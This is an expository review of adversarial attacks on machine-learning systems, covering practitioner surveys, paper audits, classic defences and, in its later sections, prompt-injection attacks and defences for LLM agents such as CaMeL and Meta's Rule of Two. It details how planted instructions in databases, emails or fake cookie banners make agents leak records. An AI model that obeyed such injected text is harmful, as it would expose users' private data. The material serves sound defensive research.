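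The Proofpoint case is the best evidence on the list that outsiders can use a substitute model against a commercial product. Raff and colleagues still consider the risk low, because the attack left other parts of the spam defences untouched. They worry more about cases like Cylance, because antivirus companies sell their products to the public and an attacker can take one apart at home. In such cases, Raff and colleagues see few alternatives to making the model itself more robust.

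Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. This makes sense for a study of attacks that use machine learning, but it also excludes the kind of simple, manual attack that Apruzzese and colleagues found in the phishing data. We therefore can't use the eight cases to estimate how common optimised attacks are compared with manual ones.

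Incident collections may be biased in both directions. Researchers publish their demonstrations and security companies disclose the flaws they find, so optimised attacks may make up a larger share of the lists than of real attacks. Criminals keep quiet about what works, and a victim who notices an attack may not know how it worked or may not want to report it. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so the lists can show that a kind of attack is possible but not how often it happens.

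An organisation can get a better estimate for its own system. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions carefully by hand. If reviewers find no attacks among $n$ randomly chosen inputs, then with 95% confidence attacks make up less than about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

of all inputs. After 3,000 clean checks, for example, the limit is 0.1%. Unlike the review of uncertain phishing pages, a random sample includes inputs that the model confidently got wrong. It still counts only attacks that the reviewers can recognise, but a piece of spam is recognisable as spam however its sender made it.

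The result can be used as the share of inputs that come from attackers in a calculation like Goodfellow's. In an example by Raff and colleagues, attacks make up 1% of inputs and always fool the ordinary model, which is 95% accurate on the rest. A robust model that did equally well on attacks and other inputs would need to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using instead. This threshold ignores the cost of training, which they say can be more than 100 times as high for a robust model.

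### When AI supplies the expertise

Much of the case that attackers don't compute gradients is about cost, since simple tactics work and attackers have little reason to pay for more elaborate ones. But those costs date from 2022, when the expertise had to come from people.

In an online discussion that year, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said he thought the expensive part of an attack was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious common feature, rather than finding the adversarial example. Without that variety, he expected Sophos to block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them on a large scale. If he was right, AI systems that write software could remove much of the expense, because they are good at engineering.

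In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences of image classifiers and asked them to write programs that produce adversarial examples. The best agent broke 21% of the 51 real implementations. Another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified defences written as exercises for students, but only 13% of the real ones.

The difference suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with messy research code. The researchers had trouble with it too. They started with 211 papers that had released code and could get the defences from only 46 to run. Agents also didn't do significantly better when given a published paper explaining how to break a defence, so knowing about an attack wasn't enough. These agents date from early 2025 at the latest, and current ones would probably do better.

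*Claudini*, a laboratory study from March 2026, reports that AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

In both studies the agents had full access to their targets and could test as often as their computing budget allowed. A criminal who has bought an antivirus product may be in a similar position, but the spammer on Facebook isn't. An AI agent can write a better attack for that spammer, but the spammer still won't know which layer blocked the last post. These experiments show that optimised attacks on models now take less human expertise, but they aren't evidence that criminals have begun to use such attacks.

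The same caution applies to reports of AI systems that hack ordinary software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known but unpatched software flaws. An older model, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. The experiment tested general hacking skill, not the ability to design an input that makes a model err.

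Better hacking could make optimised attacks more or less common. As elShehaby and Matrawy pointed out, someone with enough control over a company's network hardly needs to fool its classifier. But the same person might steal the model and use it to prepare adversarial examples in private. Raff and colleagues think white-box attacks are most likely to follow such a break-in.

Cheaper expertise also reduces the cost of simple attacks, so what matters is the difference. Suppose a campaign is worth $V$ if it gets past a detector. A simple attack succeeds with probability $r_s$ and costs $c_s$, while an optimised one succeeds with probability $r_o$ and costs $c_o$. The optimised attack is the better choice when

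$$(r_o - r_s)\,V > c_o - c_s.$$

In another invented example, a successful campaign is worth 10,000 dollars to the attacker. A simple attack costs 100 dollars and works 30% of the time, so its expected profit is 2,900 dollars. An optimised attack works 60% of the time but costs 5,000 dollars, so its expected profit is only 1,000 dollars and the attacker chooses the simple one. If AI cuts the cost of the optimised attack to 500 dollars, its expected profit rises to 5,500 dollars and the attacker should switch. But if the simple attack already worked 58% of the time, its expected profit would be 5,700 dollars and the attacker would have no reason to switch.

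Phishers who can still confuse a detector by blurring a logo are in that last position. They would have more reason to switch if detectors learned to handle blurred and cropped logos. Raff and colleagues expect a similar shift in the long run, because if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way in. They consider the risk highest for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use, because a successful attack on them is so valuable.

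## Surveys of practitioners and audits of research papers

Few companies publish details of attacks on their models, but many of the people who build those models will answer surveys. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems outsiders could reach, then compared the answers with what research papers assume.

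The researchers recruited people between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts, LinkedIn messages and Slack groups for AI workers. Respondents were not paid and did not need a background in security, but the researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. Each respondent described one project. About half had models in production, and 201 of the 271 respondents answered every question.

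### What outsiders could reach

Almost a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the training data, parameters, inputs or outputs, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing outputs. Another quarter skipped at least one of the four questions, so the true shares may be higher.

Grosse and colleagues compared this access with what six much-studied attacks require. The table splits evasion into its white-box and black-box forms.

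| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access needed | Respondents whose systems gave outsiders that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | To make the model worse by corrupting its training | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | To plant a pattern in training that later triggers a chosen output | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | To make the model err on an altered input | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
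| Evasion, black-box | The same | Inputs, without the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | To copy the model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a certain record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | To learn a sensitive property of the training data | Parameters | 4.8% |

An outsider could therefore try each attack on at least some systems, which counts in the research's favour. But four of the seven rows apply to fewer than one system in fourteen. The percentages also show only who could try an attack, not whether it would work.

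An attacker without direct access can still corrupt training by posting bad data where a company will collect it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, while 10% got more than three quarters of their data from them. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by somebody else, so an attacker could also plant a backdoor in the original model.

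Of 32 backdoor papers in the comparison, 20 assume the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents got that share of their data from public sources, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that the papers assume attackers can alter too much data. The comparison is unreliable because the printed questionnaire has no answer between 15% and 25%. The conclusion is still probably right, since a company that takes 20% of its data from the internet doesn't let any one attacker write all of that 20%.

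### How many queries an attacker gets

The other complaint about research concerns query budgets. The table compares the query limits that respondents reported with the number of queries that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
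| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the attacks need a moderate number of queries, and few systems have a moderate limit. Grosse and colleagues call this a mismatch, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, and about 29% allow at least 100. Reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would therefore make only another 5% of systems vulnerable to it. Reducing it to a handful of queries could add up to another 15.5%.

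Some of the 36.5% may also accept a few inputs, because the lowest option on the printed questionnaire was "<10". A few would be enough for an attacker who had prepared the attack on a substitute model.

The survey may also understate access because Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees, and their percentages count only access open to third parties. A criminal who signs up as a customer may have more access than these percentages reflect.

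### Earlier surveys and newer systems

In 2020, Kumar and co-authors interviewed 28 organisations, whose biggest worry was poisoning. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that most of the engineers and incident responders didn't know how to secure machine-learning systems.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, followed with a questionnaire for 139 practitioners. Some had encountered evasion or poisoning attacks at work, but ordinary security problems, such as access control and botnets, worried them more. Those who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because their application or deployment made it infeasible. Practitioners also tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures, which makes their reports of attacks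 less reliable.

For the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it in early 2024. IFF Research (2025), which ran the survey, reports that 47% had no security practices specific to AI. Telephone surveys depend less on volunteers interested in the subject than surveys shared through a link in a Slack group do.

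These findings reveal little about products built on rented language models, and newer surveys of those products have mostly covered other topics. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and added 20 case studies. It found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of training their own, and that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An attacker may be able to rent the same model and practise on it, much as the Gmail attackers practised on Magika, although the operator's prompt and tools would still be secret.

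*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen people from industry, three of whom worried about a larger attack surface. One said that opening models to other software created several entry points that were hard to protect. For instance, an agent that reads incoming email takes input from people who have no account with its operator. Someone answering a questionnaire about queries might not count these people.

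### What researchers test

Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Neural networks were the only models evaluated in 89% of the papers. Images were the main data in 63%, while malware, phishing and intrusion detection together accounted for 5%. Of the 88 papers, 80% used benchmark data for their tests, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

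More than half of the 271 practitioners surveyed worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, fewer than the 3,072 colour values in even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph.

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper can be sound on its own, and that the problem is what the papers omit as a group. They also found that authors used the same words for different attackers. One paper used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data, while another called the same kind of attacker "white-box". A third said in a single sentence that its attacker had "no access" to the model and "API access" to it.

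Some of the 88 papers did consider the system around the model. In one, the attacker exploited the step that resizes pictures. The model correctly labelled the picture it received, but resizing had turned the attacker's upload into a different picture. In another, a flat projection of a human figure made real self-driving cars stop. The cars were designed to give priority to anything shaped like a person, so they behaved as intended.

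Later reviews suggest that researchers' topics have changed more than their habits. Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote in 2024 that Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about abstract scenarios "still partially holds". *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers attacks meant to make a whole vehicle fail, and finds that most target image processing and take place in simulation. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that researchers judge attacks less strictly than defences. Its example is an attack on a medical model that would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

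In *Chasing Shadows*, the largest of these later audits, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine common faults. The papers came from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one fault. About 47% applied findings to models that hadn't been tested, and 74% didn't identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

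Evertz and colleagues also found that the same 16 kinds of attack succeeded 4.63% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against a later one. A defender who reads only that an attack "works on GPT-3.5 Turbo" can't tell which success rate applies.

Researchers have moved from photographs towards language, but many still test a convenient stand-in and generalise from it. The two audits don't establish a trend, because they covered different faults at different conferences. Nearly half of the 72 papers also used language models for security work, such as finding software flaws, rather than studying attacks on the models.

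*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) leaves out attacks based on random changes and attacks made before the system extracts its features. That is reasonable for a review of optimised attacks on tables of numbers. But it means the review can't show whether researchers have neglected the simple attacks that Gilmer and colleagues wanted them to study, or attacks that change the real objects attackers have to submit.

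### Why practitioners aren't more worried

Practitioners may be relaxed about attacks because the risk is low, because they don't notice them, or because they know little about them. The surveys offer some support for all three explanations.

Low risk is a good explanation for the quarter of respondents who gave outsiders no access, but a weaker one for the third who let anyone query their systems. Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may also help explain why people have found so few incidents.

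The surveys don't show whether practitioners miss attacks. In the 2023 questionnaire, respondents rated how likely they were to notice one, but the researchers discarded the answers as uninformative because they clustered around the middle of the scale. Without knowing how likely practitioners are to notice attacks, it's hard to interpret an absence of reported attacks, or the lack of evidence that intruders use gradients, which elShehaby and Matrawy cite in arguing against costly defences.

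There is better evidence for unfamiliarity as a reason for low concern. In the survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. But concern could also lead people to learn more about attacks.

Kakkad and colleagues report that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, they had only 12 respondents and ran six tests. The usual correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, and neither security result (0.017 and 0.035) meets that threshold. One of the machine-learning results was 0.056, which is hardly different from the higher security result.

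Knowledge of AI security may not change what companies do. Among the 271 respondents, it had no detectable relation to how much access outsiders had. But the researchers used a strict significance threshold because they ran many tests, so they would probably have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.2.

Letting people choose whether to take part can also bias a survey. Nine people looked at the 2022 questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, hadn't come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Those who answered were therefore probably better informed than average, and perhaps more exposed to attacks. The 2023 survey gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the bias from relying on volunteers.

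### Writing down an attacker's access

A company can check what access its own systems allow, so it doesn't need to estimate it from these percentages. The percentages are more useful to a researcher choosing a realistic query budget, or to a supplier whose product will run in many companies. For everyone else, the questionnaire is most useful as a checklist.

Other sources make the checklist more precise. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to state whether the attacker can read or change each component, and exactly what output the attacker sees. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) lists the assets at each stage of a system's life, and points out that a training process usually needs only to read its datasets, so it doesn't need permission to change them. For language models, *LLM in the Middle* (2025) matches threats to the kinds of deployment where they apply.

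Suppose an online marketplace filters out fake reviews with a language model it downloaded and fine-tuned. The company might write down the following.

| Part of the system | Anyone | Someone with a customer account |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can't change it | Can add reviews, which the company uses in the next training run |
| Parameters | Can download the original model but not the fine-tuned one | The same |
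| Inputs | Can't submit any | Can submit five reviews a day |
| Outputs | Can see which reviews appear | Can also see that a review was rejected |

If customer accounts are free, the second column describes what any attacker can do, and the first is almost irrelevant.

The daily limit is also less strict than it looks. One customer can submit 100 reviews in 20 days, near the bottom of the survey's scale, but an attacker with 100 accounts can submit 10,000 in the same time. That is more than enough for at least 10 of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in the comparison, provided the attacker gets enough feedback from seeing which reviews appear.

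Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on settings that are easy to change, so the company should also work out what an attacker could do if a later version of the site dropped the daily limit or showed the filter's score.

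## Defences designed after the attacker's options were mapped

Gilmer and colleagues single out one spam filter as the kind of defence they would like to see more of. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers deliberately misspelled the words most likely to mark their messages as spam, and built a filter to cope with this. A filter that scores whole words, as SpamBayes does, treats "watches" and "watch3s" as unrelated. Sculley's team instead compared short runs of characters and allowed inexact matches, so their filter can recognise a misspelling it has never seen. In a simplified example, "watches" contains five runs of three letters (wat, atc, tch, che and hes). The misspelling "watch3s" shares three of them exactly, and the other two also match if one character may differ.

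The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but Gilmer and colleagues think the defence made sense because the trick was so common at the time. They don't compare it with a filter hardened by some general method, so the example can't show that mapping produced a better defence. It does show a weakness of mapping attackers' options as a list of tricks, because a spammer who puts the text in a picture leaves the filter with no characters to compare.

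### Defences outside the classifier

Knowing what an attacker needs can also suggest a defence that doesn't change the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues mention a proposal to counter hidden voice commands by having the device notify the user whenever it receives a command. The speech model is still as easy to fool, but the attacker now has to act when nobody is in earshot or do the damage before anyone can react. The device could also wait for approval, though few people would want to approve every routine request, such as turning on a light.

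A thief might try to unlock a stolen iPhone by holding up a photograph of its owner. Apple's Face ID uses a depth map, which a flat photograph can't match, and what Gilmer and colleagues describe as a heat map of the face, so the thief needs something more elaborate.

In November 2017, about a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav said it had unlocked one with a handmade mask. Making the mask required a detailed scan of the owner's face. A street thief is unlikely to have such a scan, but an attacker targeting a particular person might get one.

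Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommend judging defences by how much work they force on the attacker. They had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They think attackers can still make objects that mislead depth-based vision, but that these objects are more conspicuous, harder to make and may not be worth the effort. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component. A system can use this by blocking people after several bad inputs, as a phone does when it starts requiring the passcode.

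### Agents that read what strangers write

An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools to do it, such as functions that send email or search a database. To be useful, it often has to read material that strangers have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material and the model follows them as if they came from the user. (Some people also use the term for hostile instructions that users type themselves.)

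*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) identifies who could attack each of ten applications and what the attacker would want. The table reorganises the analysis of seven of them to show the channels available to an attacker.

| Application | Outsiders who can write what it reads | Data it holds | What it can do | Possible harm |
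|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar assistant | Anyone who sends an email or invitation | The user's mail and calendar | Send, move and delete mail | Leaked plans, messages in the user's name, hidden warnings |
| File assistant | Anyone who supplied a file or its name | The user's files | Run commands on the computer | Leaked files, unsafe commands |
| Database agent | Anyone whose text ends up in the database | Company records | Query the database and run code | Stolen, altered or destroyed records |
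| Booking assistant | Hotels, and people who create calendar events | The customer's details and calendar | Make reservations | A dearer room than requested, leaked details |
| Coding agent | Authors of online documentation and software packages | Source code | Install packages and publish code | Insecure code, malicious packages, leaked data |
| Résumé screener | Job applicants | Other applicants' résumés | Rank and summarise | An unfair ranking |
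| Review summariser | Anyone who posts a review | Nothing private | Summarise | A biased recommendation |

Users' motives also vary. Someone with an email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because it can only do what they could do anyway. But a customer using a booking assistant might try to find out when a friend has a reservation.

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, the capabilities include altering resources that the model reads while running, such as web pages. Attackers need this capability for prompt injection through outside material.

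OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has identified prompt injection as the most significant risk for applications of this kind (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Its separate list for agents, from December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. Both lists are useful for suggesting risks to consider when mapping an attacker's options, as MITRE ATLAS is for finding precedents, but they don't contain facts about a particular company, such as who can write to its database.

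### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or filter its inputs for them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such methods will remain unreliable as long as they depend on current language models. They propose a stricter rule, under which untrusted text that an agent has read must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that limit agents in this way, some more strictly than others.

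In the most restrictive pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text in the results therefore can't mislead the model, but the developers have to think of every useful action in advance.

In a looser pattern, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can change the email's text.

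Other patterns have the model read each untrusted document in isolation. An agent that has to find this month's invoices can give each file to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending a real one. For résumés, each copy might return only fixed items such as years of experience. An applicant can still exaggerate, but can't make the model reject everybody else.

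CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this separation furthest. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes values between the steps.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, but might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. To guard against this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. The policy could block private data from being sent to an address that came from untrusted text.

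Someone has to write those policies, and each one applies to a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants approval before any computer is cut off from the network. Their 2026 extension checks the whole program for an approval step before running any of it, and can have the model repair a program that lacks one. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

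Sculley's team started from a trick that spammers used, whereas CaMeL's map lists the places where outsiders can put text. CaMeL combines this mapping with worst-case design, because it is built on the assumption that the text could contain anything. The map can go out of date if outsiders gain a new place to put text, but not if they only change the wording.

### A rule for choosing what to give up

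Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quicker check. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An email assistant can usually read mail from strangers, access private data and send messages to anyone, so an attacker could send it a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to them. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or make it ask before writing to anyone new. An agent that needs all three abilities must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

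Of the seven applications in the table, the first five have all three properties. The résumé screener has two and the review summariser has one, so both comply with Meta's rule. An applicant could still distort the screener's ranking, and a reviewer could distort the summariser's recommendation. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences and says that it doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. A company that uses a screener to decide whom to interview may consider a distorted ranking serious.

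Human approval also has limits. Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters.

Neither Meta nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measure how many tasks an agent fails because of these restrictions. Meta applies the rule to hypothetical agents, including one that writes code for a company's internal systems and reads only material whose authors the company can trace. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) gives businesses related advice. It points out that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it may take there. It tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

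### What the protection costs

Several groups have measured how much CaMeL reduces performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A model that writes its whole program in advance has to predict what each tool will return, and stronger models seem to do this better.

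*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper introduces. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

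Some of the disagreement may come from how people set CaMeL up. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output before they got reasonable results from CaMeL, because the privileged model never sees that output. The *SecureClaw* comparison also ran CaMeL's code through an adapter, so 29 out of 97 may understate what a well-configured version can do.

The benefit varies even more than the cost. Peters-Gill and colleagues also split the AgentDojo tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each set-up. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

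| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL prevented nearly all of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the defence brought no measurable benefit there on this benchmark. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite tests in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. Even for the benchmark's attacks, 949 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who can send emails freely would need about 250 tries on average to succeed.

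A rough calculation shows when the loss is worth accepting. Suppose that one task in a thousand contains an injection and that each uncompleted task costs a company one dollar. If CaMeL lowers the attack success rate by 35.6 points, as it did for GPT-4.1, and completed tasks by the five-model average of 21.6 points, it pays for itself when a successful attack costs more than

$$\frac{0.216}{0.001 \times 0.356} \approx 607 \text{ dollars}.$$

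A leaked payroll would easily cost more than that, but a biased summary of toaster reviews wouldn't. The share of tasks with an injection is a made-up figure, so a company would have to estimate it for its own agent.

Milder restrictions may reduce performance less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that checks tool calls made by agents that delegate work to one another. It reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in performance on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its security test inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been fooled, so a good result doesn't depend on how persuasive the tester's injections were.

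CaMeL has larger drawbacks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because its privileged model can't view the screen and has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the unprotected performance. That figure is 62 out of 109 tasks, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt completed 31. The protected agent also processed 1.88 times as many tokens.

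### Channels missing from the map

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. When several agents work together, their messages to one another become another channel for attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a user's request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent fetched the records, a second summarised them and a third sent the message. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the records to an outside address.

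All three agents ran CaMeL, and the first two followed their programs. The second agent then included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the records to the outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this gap exists in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted text. In each one, some user request will let that text influence what an agent plans to do. Their fix splits each request into two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The software refuses to run a request that puts tool output in the instruction part. The fix lowered completion of the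 professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Foerster and colleagues found another gap in screen-operating agents. The privileged model may sensibly include a branch that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertiser who makes a banner look like a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it and land on another website, even though the agent follows its program exactly. Labels and policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file.

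The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model. Each check failed against at least one of their attacks. One attack followed gradients to alter the pixels of an advertisement, which may be a practical use for the optimised image changes that Gilmer and colleagues found hard to connect with a real threat. The advertiser still only needs the banner to pass as an ordinary advertisement, so the change doesn't have to be invisible.

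A map can also go out of date when the defender changes the system. Many agents now add tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. If an agent that used to read only internal documents gains a tool that reads web pages, every web author has a channel to it. Meta suggests that tools declare which of its three properties they involve, so that software could automatically block or flag a risky combination. This would help when tool authors declare those properties correctly.
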